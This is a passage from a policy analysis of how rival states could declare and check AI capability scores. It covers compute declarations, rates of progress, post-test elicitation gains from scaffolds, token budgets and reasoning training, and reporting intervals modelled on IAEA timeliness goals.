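A rival can use a state's declared computing capacity to work out how large a training run is possible. Suppose a state declares 100,000 advanced chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40 percent of that capacity in practice. The chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The rival could then rule out a run ten times that size in that time unless the state builds or rents more capacity.

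IFP wants the United States to develop tools for this kind of checking. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would organize hardware for testing, prize competitions and one fully verifiable data center. IFP also proposes that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing capacity without the other side's cooperation. These methods would remain useful if relations broke down, as they did before New START's data exchange stopped.

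Computing capacity reveals little about what a given model can do, however. Chips that could train a new model may be busy serving customers. Like training computation, capacity does not reflect gains from scaffolds or better training methods, and the latter account for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale in Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year. A rival can use capacity figures to rule out some dangers, but in a crisis it cannot use them to determine whether the other state's AI could have broken into a power company.

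Companies may not find computing capacity any easier to disclose than capability scores. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as its example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Governments could report only a national total, which would hide each company's share.

### Declaring the rate of progress

States could also declare how fast their best models are improving, which a rival could use to update an old score. If a state's best model scored 150 on an index in January and its models are gaining 8 points a year, the rival can expect the state's best model to score about 156 by October. If the pace has doubled to 16 points a year, the rival should expect about 162.

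A rate of change can also stay accurate when a government misreports its scores. A government that always understates its scores by 10 points will still report the correct growth. To make its progress look slower than it is, it would have to understate its scores by more each year.

The best-developed version is Anthropic's threshold of a doubled rate of progress. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This matters because a change of pace shows up slowly in scores. In the example above, the faster pace would take three months to add 2 extra points, which is no more than the measurement error in the previous section's example. The developer's researchers may know much sooner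 that their work has sped up.

Anthropic's threshold applies only if automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Rival states would need to change this condition, since an old score would go out of date just as fast if the pace doubled because a company had bought far more chips.

States should also declare a range instead of a yes or no. In its public August report, Anthropic put its speed-up below a factor of 2, but in the private version the company conceded that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Both statements could be honest, but a rival that saw only the public one would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below 2.

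IFP would use thresholds for research automation to decide when developers should change course. Analysts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to shift people and chips to new applications or to safety work. IFP argues that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance may still agree on what to do if it passes a given threshold. It also recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. None of IFP's 23 proposals would have governments exchange scores, but governments could use a declared rate to decide when they need to. Two governments could agree that each gets two extra re-tests if the other's rate doubles.

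Outsiders would have trouble checking a declared rate. IFP noted in August that Anthropic's measurements showed a faster trend in capabilities, but those of the research group Epoch AI did not. METR had staff inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, and its estimate of the company's speed-up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A rival government without that access would have to rely on models the other side had already released.

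## How far a fixed model's score rises after it is tested

How well regular reports or a margin can keep a declared score useful depends on how much a fixed model's score rises after its test, and how evenly. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks in January. If better use of the model adds one task a month, a half-yearly report is never off by more than about six tasks, and a margin of six covers the gain. But if the score stays at 40 for five months and a new method then adds 30 tasks within a week, the January report is 30 tasks too low, and any margin the government would have thought reasonable in January is too small. Researchers have been measuring such gains since 2023, with results ranging from no gain to a score six times as high.

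### Gains measured in training computation

Ten extra points on a math test may be a bigger improvement than ten on a test of general knowledge. To compare gains on different tests, Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, which Eli and Joel later adopted for their forecasts. Researchers take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score with and without some technique. They estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

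One of their cases is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It outscored GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks for factual knowledge, math and questions about dates. OpenAI had used about 20 times as much computation to train GPT-3, so the gain on these benchmarks is above 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times its computation, which shows only that the gain there is above 7. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent as much computation as the original training.

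Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a fivefold gain equals nearly nine months of ordinary progress. Some techniques also required much more computation per answer. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best improved performance on a math test more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation.

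These figures are rough and cover only techniques from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' papers, which often lacked the comparison they needed. They did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains also varied greatly between tests. OpenAI's early method of training models to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions, but nothing on many other language tests. Developers also now build many of these techniques into their models before release, and a model that already reasons step by step and uses a search engine cannot gain from being taught to do so again.

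### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR measured later gains directly in an experiment published in March 2024. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, cloning a simple web game and answering hard science questions, with 500,000 tokens allowed for each. It first tested the raw version of GPT-4, straight from its main training, in a basic scaffold that only let it run commands and code. It then tested later versions of GPT-4 in the same scaffold, up to OpenAI's update of June 2023. Finally, METR kept that version and improved the scaffold by adding tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that rated eight possible actions at every step and chose the best.

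OpenAI's further training raised the success rate from 5 to 30 percent. METR got a similar improvement by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's work on the scaffold raised the rate only from 30 to 38 percent, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment suggests that a rival should worry more about a developer that keeps training its model than about outsiders with clever scaffolds. But the rise from 5 to 30 percent overstates how out of date a declared score could become, because no government would declare the score of a raw model, and METR had spent only a day or two trying to improve the raw model's results. The rise from 30 to 38 percent may understate the problem, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and METR's tasks did not focus on dangerous skills, for which developers may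 have left more room for improvement.

### More computation for each answer

In METR's experiment, performance had leveled off by 500,000 tokens. Recent models keep improving well beyond that point, at least on network intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, showed this with the security company Irregular in March 2026. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 can benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

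Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that completes 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens and might complete 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add between 5 and 6 points. If the price of a token halves, a user can buy twice as many tokens for the same amount, and the score rises by 5 or 6 points without any work on the model. Prices fall gradually enough for a government to include this gain in a margin.

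However, a government can raise its budget overnight. If the same trend continued, a state that spent 100 times as much per task during a crisis would gain about 36 points immediately, too fast for any reporting cycle to catch. The best protection is to declare scores at several budgets, so that the rival can see how quickly the score rises with budget and estimate it at an untested one.

The effect is also large when testers measure the length of task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a recent model whose time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when testers raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. (AISI's time horizon is the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, which is a stricter measure than METR's.) Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a tight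 limit stops the model on the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have declared that their model could not do it, and a rival could have disproved this by paying for a longer run.

The gain from a larger token budget depends on the test and on how high the usual limit already is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on some tests and slightly more on others. The last column of the table gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

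| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
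| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Less than 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose by only 1.3 points, but the testers had raised the computation limit by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when testing stopped. On HealthBench, 600 times the usual computation hardly raised scores. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. A declared score for network intrusion can therefore become outdated as models are given more computation, while one for medical advice may not.

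The gains behind these averages differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 8 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. Intruders usually get such feedback, since they can see whether they have broken in. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and consider their results a lower bound.

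### Different scaffolds for the same model

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on software tasks by almost 40 percent over that of the strongest model in a basic scaffold. A newer model in a basic scaffold typically did worse than the previous generation's best agent, so a good scaffold could raise the score more than a new model could. By late 2025, the gap between the best scaffolds and basic ones had narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or people had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

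METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports the view that scaffolds matter less than they did. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI developed for their own models. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5 percent. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. Large budgets may therefore help less on METR's software tasks than on AISI's intrusion tasks.

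*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences when it tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold, while GPT-5.5's varied by 6. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted before collecting the data that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds.

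The 28-point difference excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of its poor result. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning. With it on, the models may do more of their own planning and depend less on a scaffold for it.

Changing the scaffold can affect token use much more than the success rate. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tried three scaffolds with two Chinese models and found that the success rate differed by no more than 8 points. But one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. If testers set a tight token limit, a model using the less efficient scaffold would run out of tokens and score lower.

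METR's and Starace's results may differ because METR compared scaffolds that skilled engineers had already refined, whereas Starace compared a plain scaffold with more structured ones. A government that tests its model with a good scaffold probably need not expect a big rise in its score when someone builds another. If it uses a poor one, its declared score could be 20 or 30 points too low from the start. In an older result by Pimpale and colleagues, which Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 33 percent of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with more.

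### What a small budget can add

Gains also depend on how much someone spends on improving the agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to eight hours on a single H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters and no help from human experts or stronger models. The agent began with a success rate of 58 percent on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. Their best method, which revised the agent's instructions after each failure, raised the rate to over 80 percent.

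Part of this gain comes from the counting method. The 58 percent is the success rate for a single attempt, while the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. An intruder who has copied a file can attack it as often as necessary, so the higher figure applies. But a login page that locks the account after a few failures prevents this, and cheap methods added less in tests of that kind. Returns also diminished as the number of attempts grew.

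The experiment used a small model and easy tasks, so its percentages do not carry over to a state's strongest model, though the low cost may. If a few dollars can produce a gain of this size, a government cannot realistically track everyone who might produce one, and should have its own testers try the cheap methods before it declares a score.

### What reasoning training added

In September 2024, six months after METR's experiment appeared, OpenAI introduced o1, the first *reasoning model*. To make one, developers train a model further after its main training, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. The model learns to work through long chains of steps before it answers.

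DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much further training could raise a model's score. The Chinese company took a model fresh from its main training and trained it further using only rewards, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When it answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer, it reached 86.7 percent. Its performance jumped about four-fifths of the way through this training, when engineers doubled the maximum length of its answers.

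Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a compute-equivalent gain of around 10 for early reasoning models, with a range from 1 to 100. A gain of 10 means that a model improved as much as it would have with ten times the training computation. Developers probably achieved this with less than 20 percent more training computation. The reasoning training and the longer answers contributed about equally, each worth roughly a threefold increase in training computation. Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model some of the reasoning models came from. It found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and the largest gains in math and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers.

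Reasoning training is the best evidence against relying on margins. In the spring of 2024, a government could reasonably have added 8 points to its score to allow for later gains, based on METR's result. By the end of the year, its engineers could have applied reasoning training to the same model and raised its score by far more than that, at least in math and programming. A rival could not have foreseen this from the record of earlier scaffolds.

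Further training also uses more computation than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's lower training computation to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. When further training uses this much computation, the result is arguably a new model, and an update trigger based on total training computation might apply to it.

A new version of a model can also keep the old name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. AISI concluded that "capability jumps do not always require new model releases". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the newer version as much stronger than the earlier one, which was an internal checkpoint. If a government had declared a score for "Mythos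 Preview" without identifying the version, its rival would not have known which one it meant.

### Poor first tests and new methods

If a model's score rises after January, either the January testers missed something and the declaration was wrong from the start, or somebody has since found a better method and the declaration was correct in January but is now out of date. The studies above contain both kinds of gain.

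| Source of the gain | Size | Could testers have found it on the first day? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger token budgets (McFadyen and colleagues) | Up to about 12 points on average | Yes, if they were willing to pay |
| A more structured scaffold (Starace) | Up to 28 points | Yes |
| Repeated attempts and revised instructions (Wei and colleagues) | From 58 to over 80 percent | Yes |
| Reasoning training (*DeepSeek-R1*) | From 15.6 to 77.9 percent | Only if their country's developers already knew the method |

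Most of the recent gains are therefore evidence of poor first tests. This supports the case for declared scores, because a government can fix a poor test by spending more on it but cannot predict later inventions. It also makes these studies a bad basis for estimating how quickly a carefully measured score goes out of date. A government that had already used the best scaffold would count the same improvement twice if it added 28 points for later gains.

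Retesting the frozen copy from the previous section can separate the two kinds of gain. In that example, January's model scored 40 with January's methods and 62 with September's. Suppose a stronger team tests the same copy, using only scaffolds, instructions and budgets that were available in January, and gets 52. Then 12 of the 22 extra tasks come from a poor first test, and the other 10 from methods that appeared later. The team would have to take care to exclude later methods, because engineers who know what worked in September will find it hard not to use that knowledge.

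The distinction is less clear for further training. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that further training mostly draws out abilities that a model acquired in its main training. Its author's team raised the average score of a small open model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the main training unchanged. The essay accepts that further training sometimes teaches new skills. Whether the skills are new matters little to a rival state. Even if DeepSeek's model already had the ability to solve competition problems, testers who did not know about reasoning training could not have measured it.

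### Whether later gains are shrinking

As developers get better at preparing their models, outsiders might find fewer ways to raise the scores. Scaffolds for software tasks fit this pattern, since they produced large gains in 2024 but almost none in METR's 2026 comparison. Repeated attempts fit it too. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, and the advantage of ten attempts was smaller for newer models on all five of their main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

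Newer models gain more from larger token budgets than older ones did. Older models tended to lose track of their work or repeat the same failed command, so extra tokens were mostly wasted. Newer models can recover from mistakes and keep working for longer. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. AISI's intrusion tests show a similar change, and the gap between a model's scores at low and high limits has widened.

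A government should therefore not assume that a well-prepared model will keep the score it had at release. It can probably allow for smaller gains from new scaffolds on software tasks than it would have in 2024, but it should allow for larger gains from test-time compute, especially in network intrusion. Starace's result is a reason for caution about scaffolds too, but one experiment with unequal tools cannot outweigh METR's comparisons and AISI's trend.

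None of this evidence shows that inventions on the scale of reasoning training have become rarer. Developers can only prepare a model with methods that exist, so even a model that is perfectly elicited today will gain from a method that someone discovers next year, and it may gain more than a weak model would. Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements became effective only once models were large enough.

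### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and improve it, including by changing the weights, without telling anyone. Outsiders working with a closed model can use only the access the developer sells them, as METR found with GPT-4, and the developer can observe or stop them.

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 models and published several smaller models that it had improved using R1's reasoning. AISI found that small open models could rival larger, more expensive ones at changing people's political opinions after researchers had trained them specifically for persuasion. That training helped more than making the models bigger. A general capability score declared when such a model was released would not have shown how persuasive it could become.

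If a government declares a ceiling for an open-weight model's score, the thousands of people who work on the model, including strangers in other countries, may raise the score above it. It would be more sensible for the government to promise only that the score was accurate for the published file on a certain date, with certain methods.

A rival needs the declaration less in this case because it can download the same file, run its own tests, and try to improve the model to see how far the score rises. But it cannot see a private copy that the other state has trained on secret data, such as software flaws its spies have collected. A useful declaration would cover the strongest such copy the government holds, although the government would be most reluctant to discuss that one.

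Open-weight models, like Concordia AI's quarterly results, set a minimum for declared scores. This minimum applies to every state because any government can download the models. AISI's December 2025 report put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test, so the minimum can be well below what a leading state's models can do.

### What repeated tests of a frozen model would settle

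The studies above mostly compare methods at a single point in time. They show how much a scaffold or a budget can change a score, but not whether a particular model's gains arrive steadily or all at once, and the choice between reporting rules depends on that timing. Suppose two fixed models each gain 12 points in a year. One gains 3, 4, 2 and 3 points in successive quarters, and the other gains 0, 0, 12 and 0. A quarterly margin of 4 points would cover every gain of the first model. For the second model, it would be 8 points too small in the third quarter and unnecessary in the other three.

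To measure how far a model's score rises after its first test, testers could freeze several models and test each one every three months. Each time, they would repeat the original test exactly, to check that the equipment and scoring had not changed, and then run it again with the best methods known by that date, at several token budgets. A separate team would try to improve on the first result using only methods from before the freeze, which would show how much the original testers had missed. The tasks would have to stay secret, or later methods might succeed only because people had tuned them to the test.

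The testers would need repeated runs to detect small changes. In the earlier example of a model with a 40 percent chance of success on each of 100 tasks, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the testers averaged ten runs each time, the standard deviation would fall to about 2 points, and they could usually detect a gain of 5 points. At AISI's average of $10 per run of a task with a 50-million-token limit, ten runs of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 per model, which any government could afford.

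A year without a large rise in a fixed model's score would be weak evidence that no large rise will come later. If a method as important as reasoning training appears once every three years on average, there is about a 70 percent chance that none will appear in a given year. Testing more models at once would not solve this, because a new method tends to improve many of them in the same month.

Researchers could get a longer record sooner by using older public models, and governments could do the same when checking their margins. A team could take an open-weight model from 2023, apply later methods in order of publication, and record the score after each. A few months of work would give a record of several years of gains. The record would cover only older and weaker models, and the team would have to avoid using hindsight to improve the early steps. But it would show whether reasoning training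 was a rare exception or one of several jumps that a government with a modest margin would have missed.

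## How old a score can be before it misleads a rival

Even if no fixed model ever improved, a declared score would go out of date as soon as the state had a stronger model. A rival can accept some error of this kind, but how much depends on what could happen before the next score arrives. The IAEA faced a similar question about nuclear material and chose to inspect most often where a state could build a weapon fastest.

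### How the IAEA sets its intervals

In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA estimates a *conversion time* for each kind of nuclear material, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency then sets a *timeliness goal*, which is the longest time that should pass before inspectors notice that a bomb's worth is missing.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
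|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors' deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material follow the time a state would need to turn it into bomb parts, except for metal, which a state could shape into parts weeks before the deadline. The amount treated as enough for a bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Two governments exchanging AI scores would also need figures for how large an error matters and how quickly it could do harm.

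The IAEA pessimistically assumes that a state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the bomb's non-nuclear parts. It accepts longer intervals between checks for a state that it has found to have no hidden nuclear activities. By the 2022 edition of the glossary, the IAEA was setting the frequency of checks for each state using six factors, including the country's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. Rival governments could similarly let a state report less often if its earlier scores had held up in re-tests.

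### What corresponds to conversion time in AI

For computer intrusion, the AI equivalent of conversion time is close to zero, because a finished model can start work at once. AISI reported on December 1, 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could take over AISI's hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. By the IAEA's reasoning, a rival would need to hear of such a capability within days, which is too fast for any regular exchange of scores.

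Other uses take longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the organization's standard for an employee, although two led its index of general capability. A state with such a model could not immediately replace its analysts with it. Armed forces would also need time to connect a new model to their own systems and train people to use it.

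A rival must also consider how long its own defenses take to put in place. If a power company needs three months to replace vulnerable equipment, a warning two weeks before an attack is of little use, even if the score is recent.

For the broader question of which state is ahead, the most useful comparison is between the score's age and the length of the lead. If the leading state is eight months ahead and its latest declared score is eight months old, the trailing state will just have reached that score. Its officials may conclude that the two states are level, even though the leader is still eight months ahead.

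### How fast scores are rising

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Globaia, the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. A reporting cycle chosen in 2023 would therefore have allowed roughly twice the intended error by 2025.

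In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174. Epoch AI had fitted a trend to models released up to June, which gave 168 for November, with a 90 percent range from about 164 to 174. The new record was near the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend.

If METR's 2026 update is right, the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task they can handle, is growing tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. In August, IFP still gave a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-term trend. In the eight months after a report, the horizon would grow 2.2-fold at the slower rate and 4.6-fold at the faster one.

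AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the network intrusion tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months, having grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. Results on its simulated company networks changed more abruptly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had never succeeded. That network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could compromise a defended company network.

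A small difference in general capability separated failure from success. Lee put Sol at 162 and Astra at 166 on Epoch AI's index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At 14 points a year, those 4 points are about three and a half months of progress. A rival that knew a state's index score only to within 5 points could not have told whether the state had reached Astra's level or only Sol's.

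Some skills unrelated to security improve just as fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of games at its base difficulty. A government that declared its score for such a skill twice a year could go from a very low score to a very high one between consecutive reports.

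### How far the United States leads

Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An estimate from August 2026 put the gap at about eight months. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart found in October that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly indicates the same gap.

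The lag between Chinese and American models has varied widely around its average. It is calculated here from Epoch AI's published scores, as the time since an American model first scored as high as the best Chinese model on a given date. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, was nearly 15 months behind. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was about one month behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was a little over four months behind.

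These lags are approximate. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 has a 90 percent range of about 5 points, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. The lags also compare public release dates, and either country may have had stronger models in private use. Still, a rival can reasonably use a lead of four to eight months to decide how much error it can accept.

### The largest error

The age of a declared score depends on the reporting cycle and on the delay between the date it describes and the date the rival receives it. The next section considers the causes of that delay. If a government describes its models as of January 1 and July 1, and each report takes two months to arrive, the January score reaches the rival on March 1. It remains the latest available until September 1, when it is eight months old. Under steady growth, the largest error is therefore

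yearly growth × (cycle + delay) / 12,

with the cycle and delay in months. At 14 points a year, a half-yearly cycle with a two-month delay gives 14 × 8 / 12, or 9.3 points. That is exactly the progress in an eight-month lead. The table gives the same sum for other schedules, and the growth in time horizon over the same period.

| Cycle | Delay | Largest error on the index | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth in time horizon, tenfold a year |
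|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 4.7 points | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 months | 9.3 points | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 12 months | 2 months | 16.3 points | 4 times | 14.7 times |

With yearly reporting, a state's last declared index score could understate its current score by nearly twice the gap that an eight-month lead represents. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that governments monitoring AI for their own planning will find yearly assessments too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

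The quarterly schedule cuts the error to half the lead, but governments cannot reduce it much further by reporting more often. To know the index score to within 2 points, a rival would need a score less than 1.7 months old, so with a two-month delay even daily reports would arrive too late.

The error is largest just before a new report arrives. In the half-yearly example, the score would on average be five months old and 5.8 points too low. However, a crisis can come on any day, and a government might start one when it knows its rival's information is oldest.

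The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't adjust the old score, but a rival that knows the trend can add the expected growth. In June 2026 the best score was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5. Five months later the record was 174, so a rival still using the June score would have been 11.5 points too low. Adding 5.8 points for five months of expected growth would have reduced the error to 5.7 points.

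A rival that always adjusts old scores for a known trend can remove much of the error, and could accept a longer reporting cycle. The adjustment doesn't account for changes that nobody predicted, which a rival would most want to know about. It may also be wrong for a particular state, because the trend covers every leading developer. A state that has just lost access to chips, or built several large data centers, may depart from that trend.

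### When a trigger does better than a calendar

If scores grow steadily, reporting every rise of 5 index points is the same as reporting at fixed intervals. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by 5 points every 4.3 months, so both rules would produce reports on the same days. Either rule would leave an error of up to 5 points with no reporting delay, or up to 7.3 points with a two-month delay.

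A trigger, which requires a new report once a score has changed by a set amount, has an advantage over fixed reporting dates only when progress is uneven. Control engineers have studied such triggers as *event-triggered sampling*, in which a sensor reports only when the temperature has changed by a set amount, rather than at fixed times. Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson compared the two methods in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue Sampling for First Order Stochastic Systems* (2002).

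One of their cases is a quantity that wanders at random, with the variance of its change growing by σ² per unit of time. If a sensor reports at fixed intervals of *h*, the squared error averages σ²*h*/2. If it reports whenever the quantity has moved by *a* in either direction since the last report, the reports come *a*²/σ² apart on average, and the squared error averages *a*²/6. The two methods produce the same average number of reports when *h* = *a*²/σ². At that rate, reporting at fixed intervals gives an average squared error of *a*²/2, three times that of reporting on movement.

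Unlike a score that wanders randomly, the best AI capability score climbs and almost never falls. When growth is steady, reports triggered by a change in the score have no advantage over reports on fixed dates. Rare, large jumps can give triggered reports a bigger advantage than random wandering does. If all 14 points of a year's growth came in a single week, a trigger with no delay would need one report and leave almost no error, while yearly reports could leave the rival's estimate 14 points too low for months.

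The best score in the Epoch AI data has risen unevenly. It rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. In the last months of 2024, it rose by 6 points in about three months, when OpenAI followed o1-mini with o1.

As a rough comparison, a 5-point trigger applied to that record would have produced four reports between September 12, 2024 and June 9, 2026, in December 2024, August 2025, December 2025 and April 2026. A calendar rule requiring a report every five months would also have produced four.

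| Rule | Average error with no delay | Largest error with no delay | Largest error with a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after a 5-point rise | 1.3 points | 4.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Report every five months | 2.4 points | 7.6 points | 8.7 points |

Without a delay, the trigger would have cut the average error nearly in half compared with the calendar. The calendar's largest error would have lasted only a day, but scores declared under it would have been more than 6 points too low on two other occasions. The trigger's largest error would have been 2.8 points smaller than the calendar's without a delay, but only 1.3 points smaller with a two-month delay. A government that cannot test and report quickly therefore loses much of the benefit of a trigger.

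This comparison makes the trigger look better than it is because it treats the scores as exact. In the summer of 2025, the best model was 4.8 points above the last declared one for two months without triggering a report, but a slightly higher score by chance would have triggered one. The IAEA usually limits the chance of a false alarm in its accounts of nuclear material to 5 percent or less. Suppose each index score has an uncertainty like Kimi K3's, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. A government would then need a trigger of at least about 3.5 points, or three months of growth, to keep false alarms at 5 percent per test.

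The IAEA also distinguishes between a state taking a bomb's worth of material at once and removing a little at a time until it has enough. The agency's timeliness goals concern sudden losses, while its periodic accounting of all material can reveal slow ones. For AI scores, a trigger would cover sudden changes and a regular report slow ones, which supports using both.

### When the scale changes

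The index's scale changes as tests saturate and testers revise them, but the calculations so far have treated a point on it as a fixed unit.

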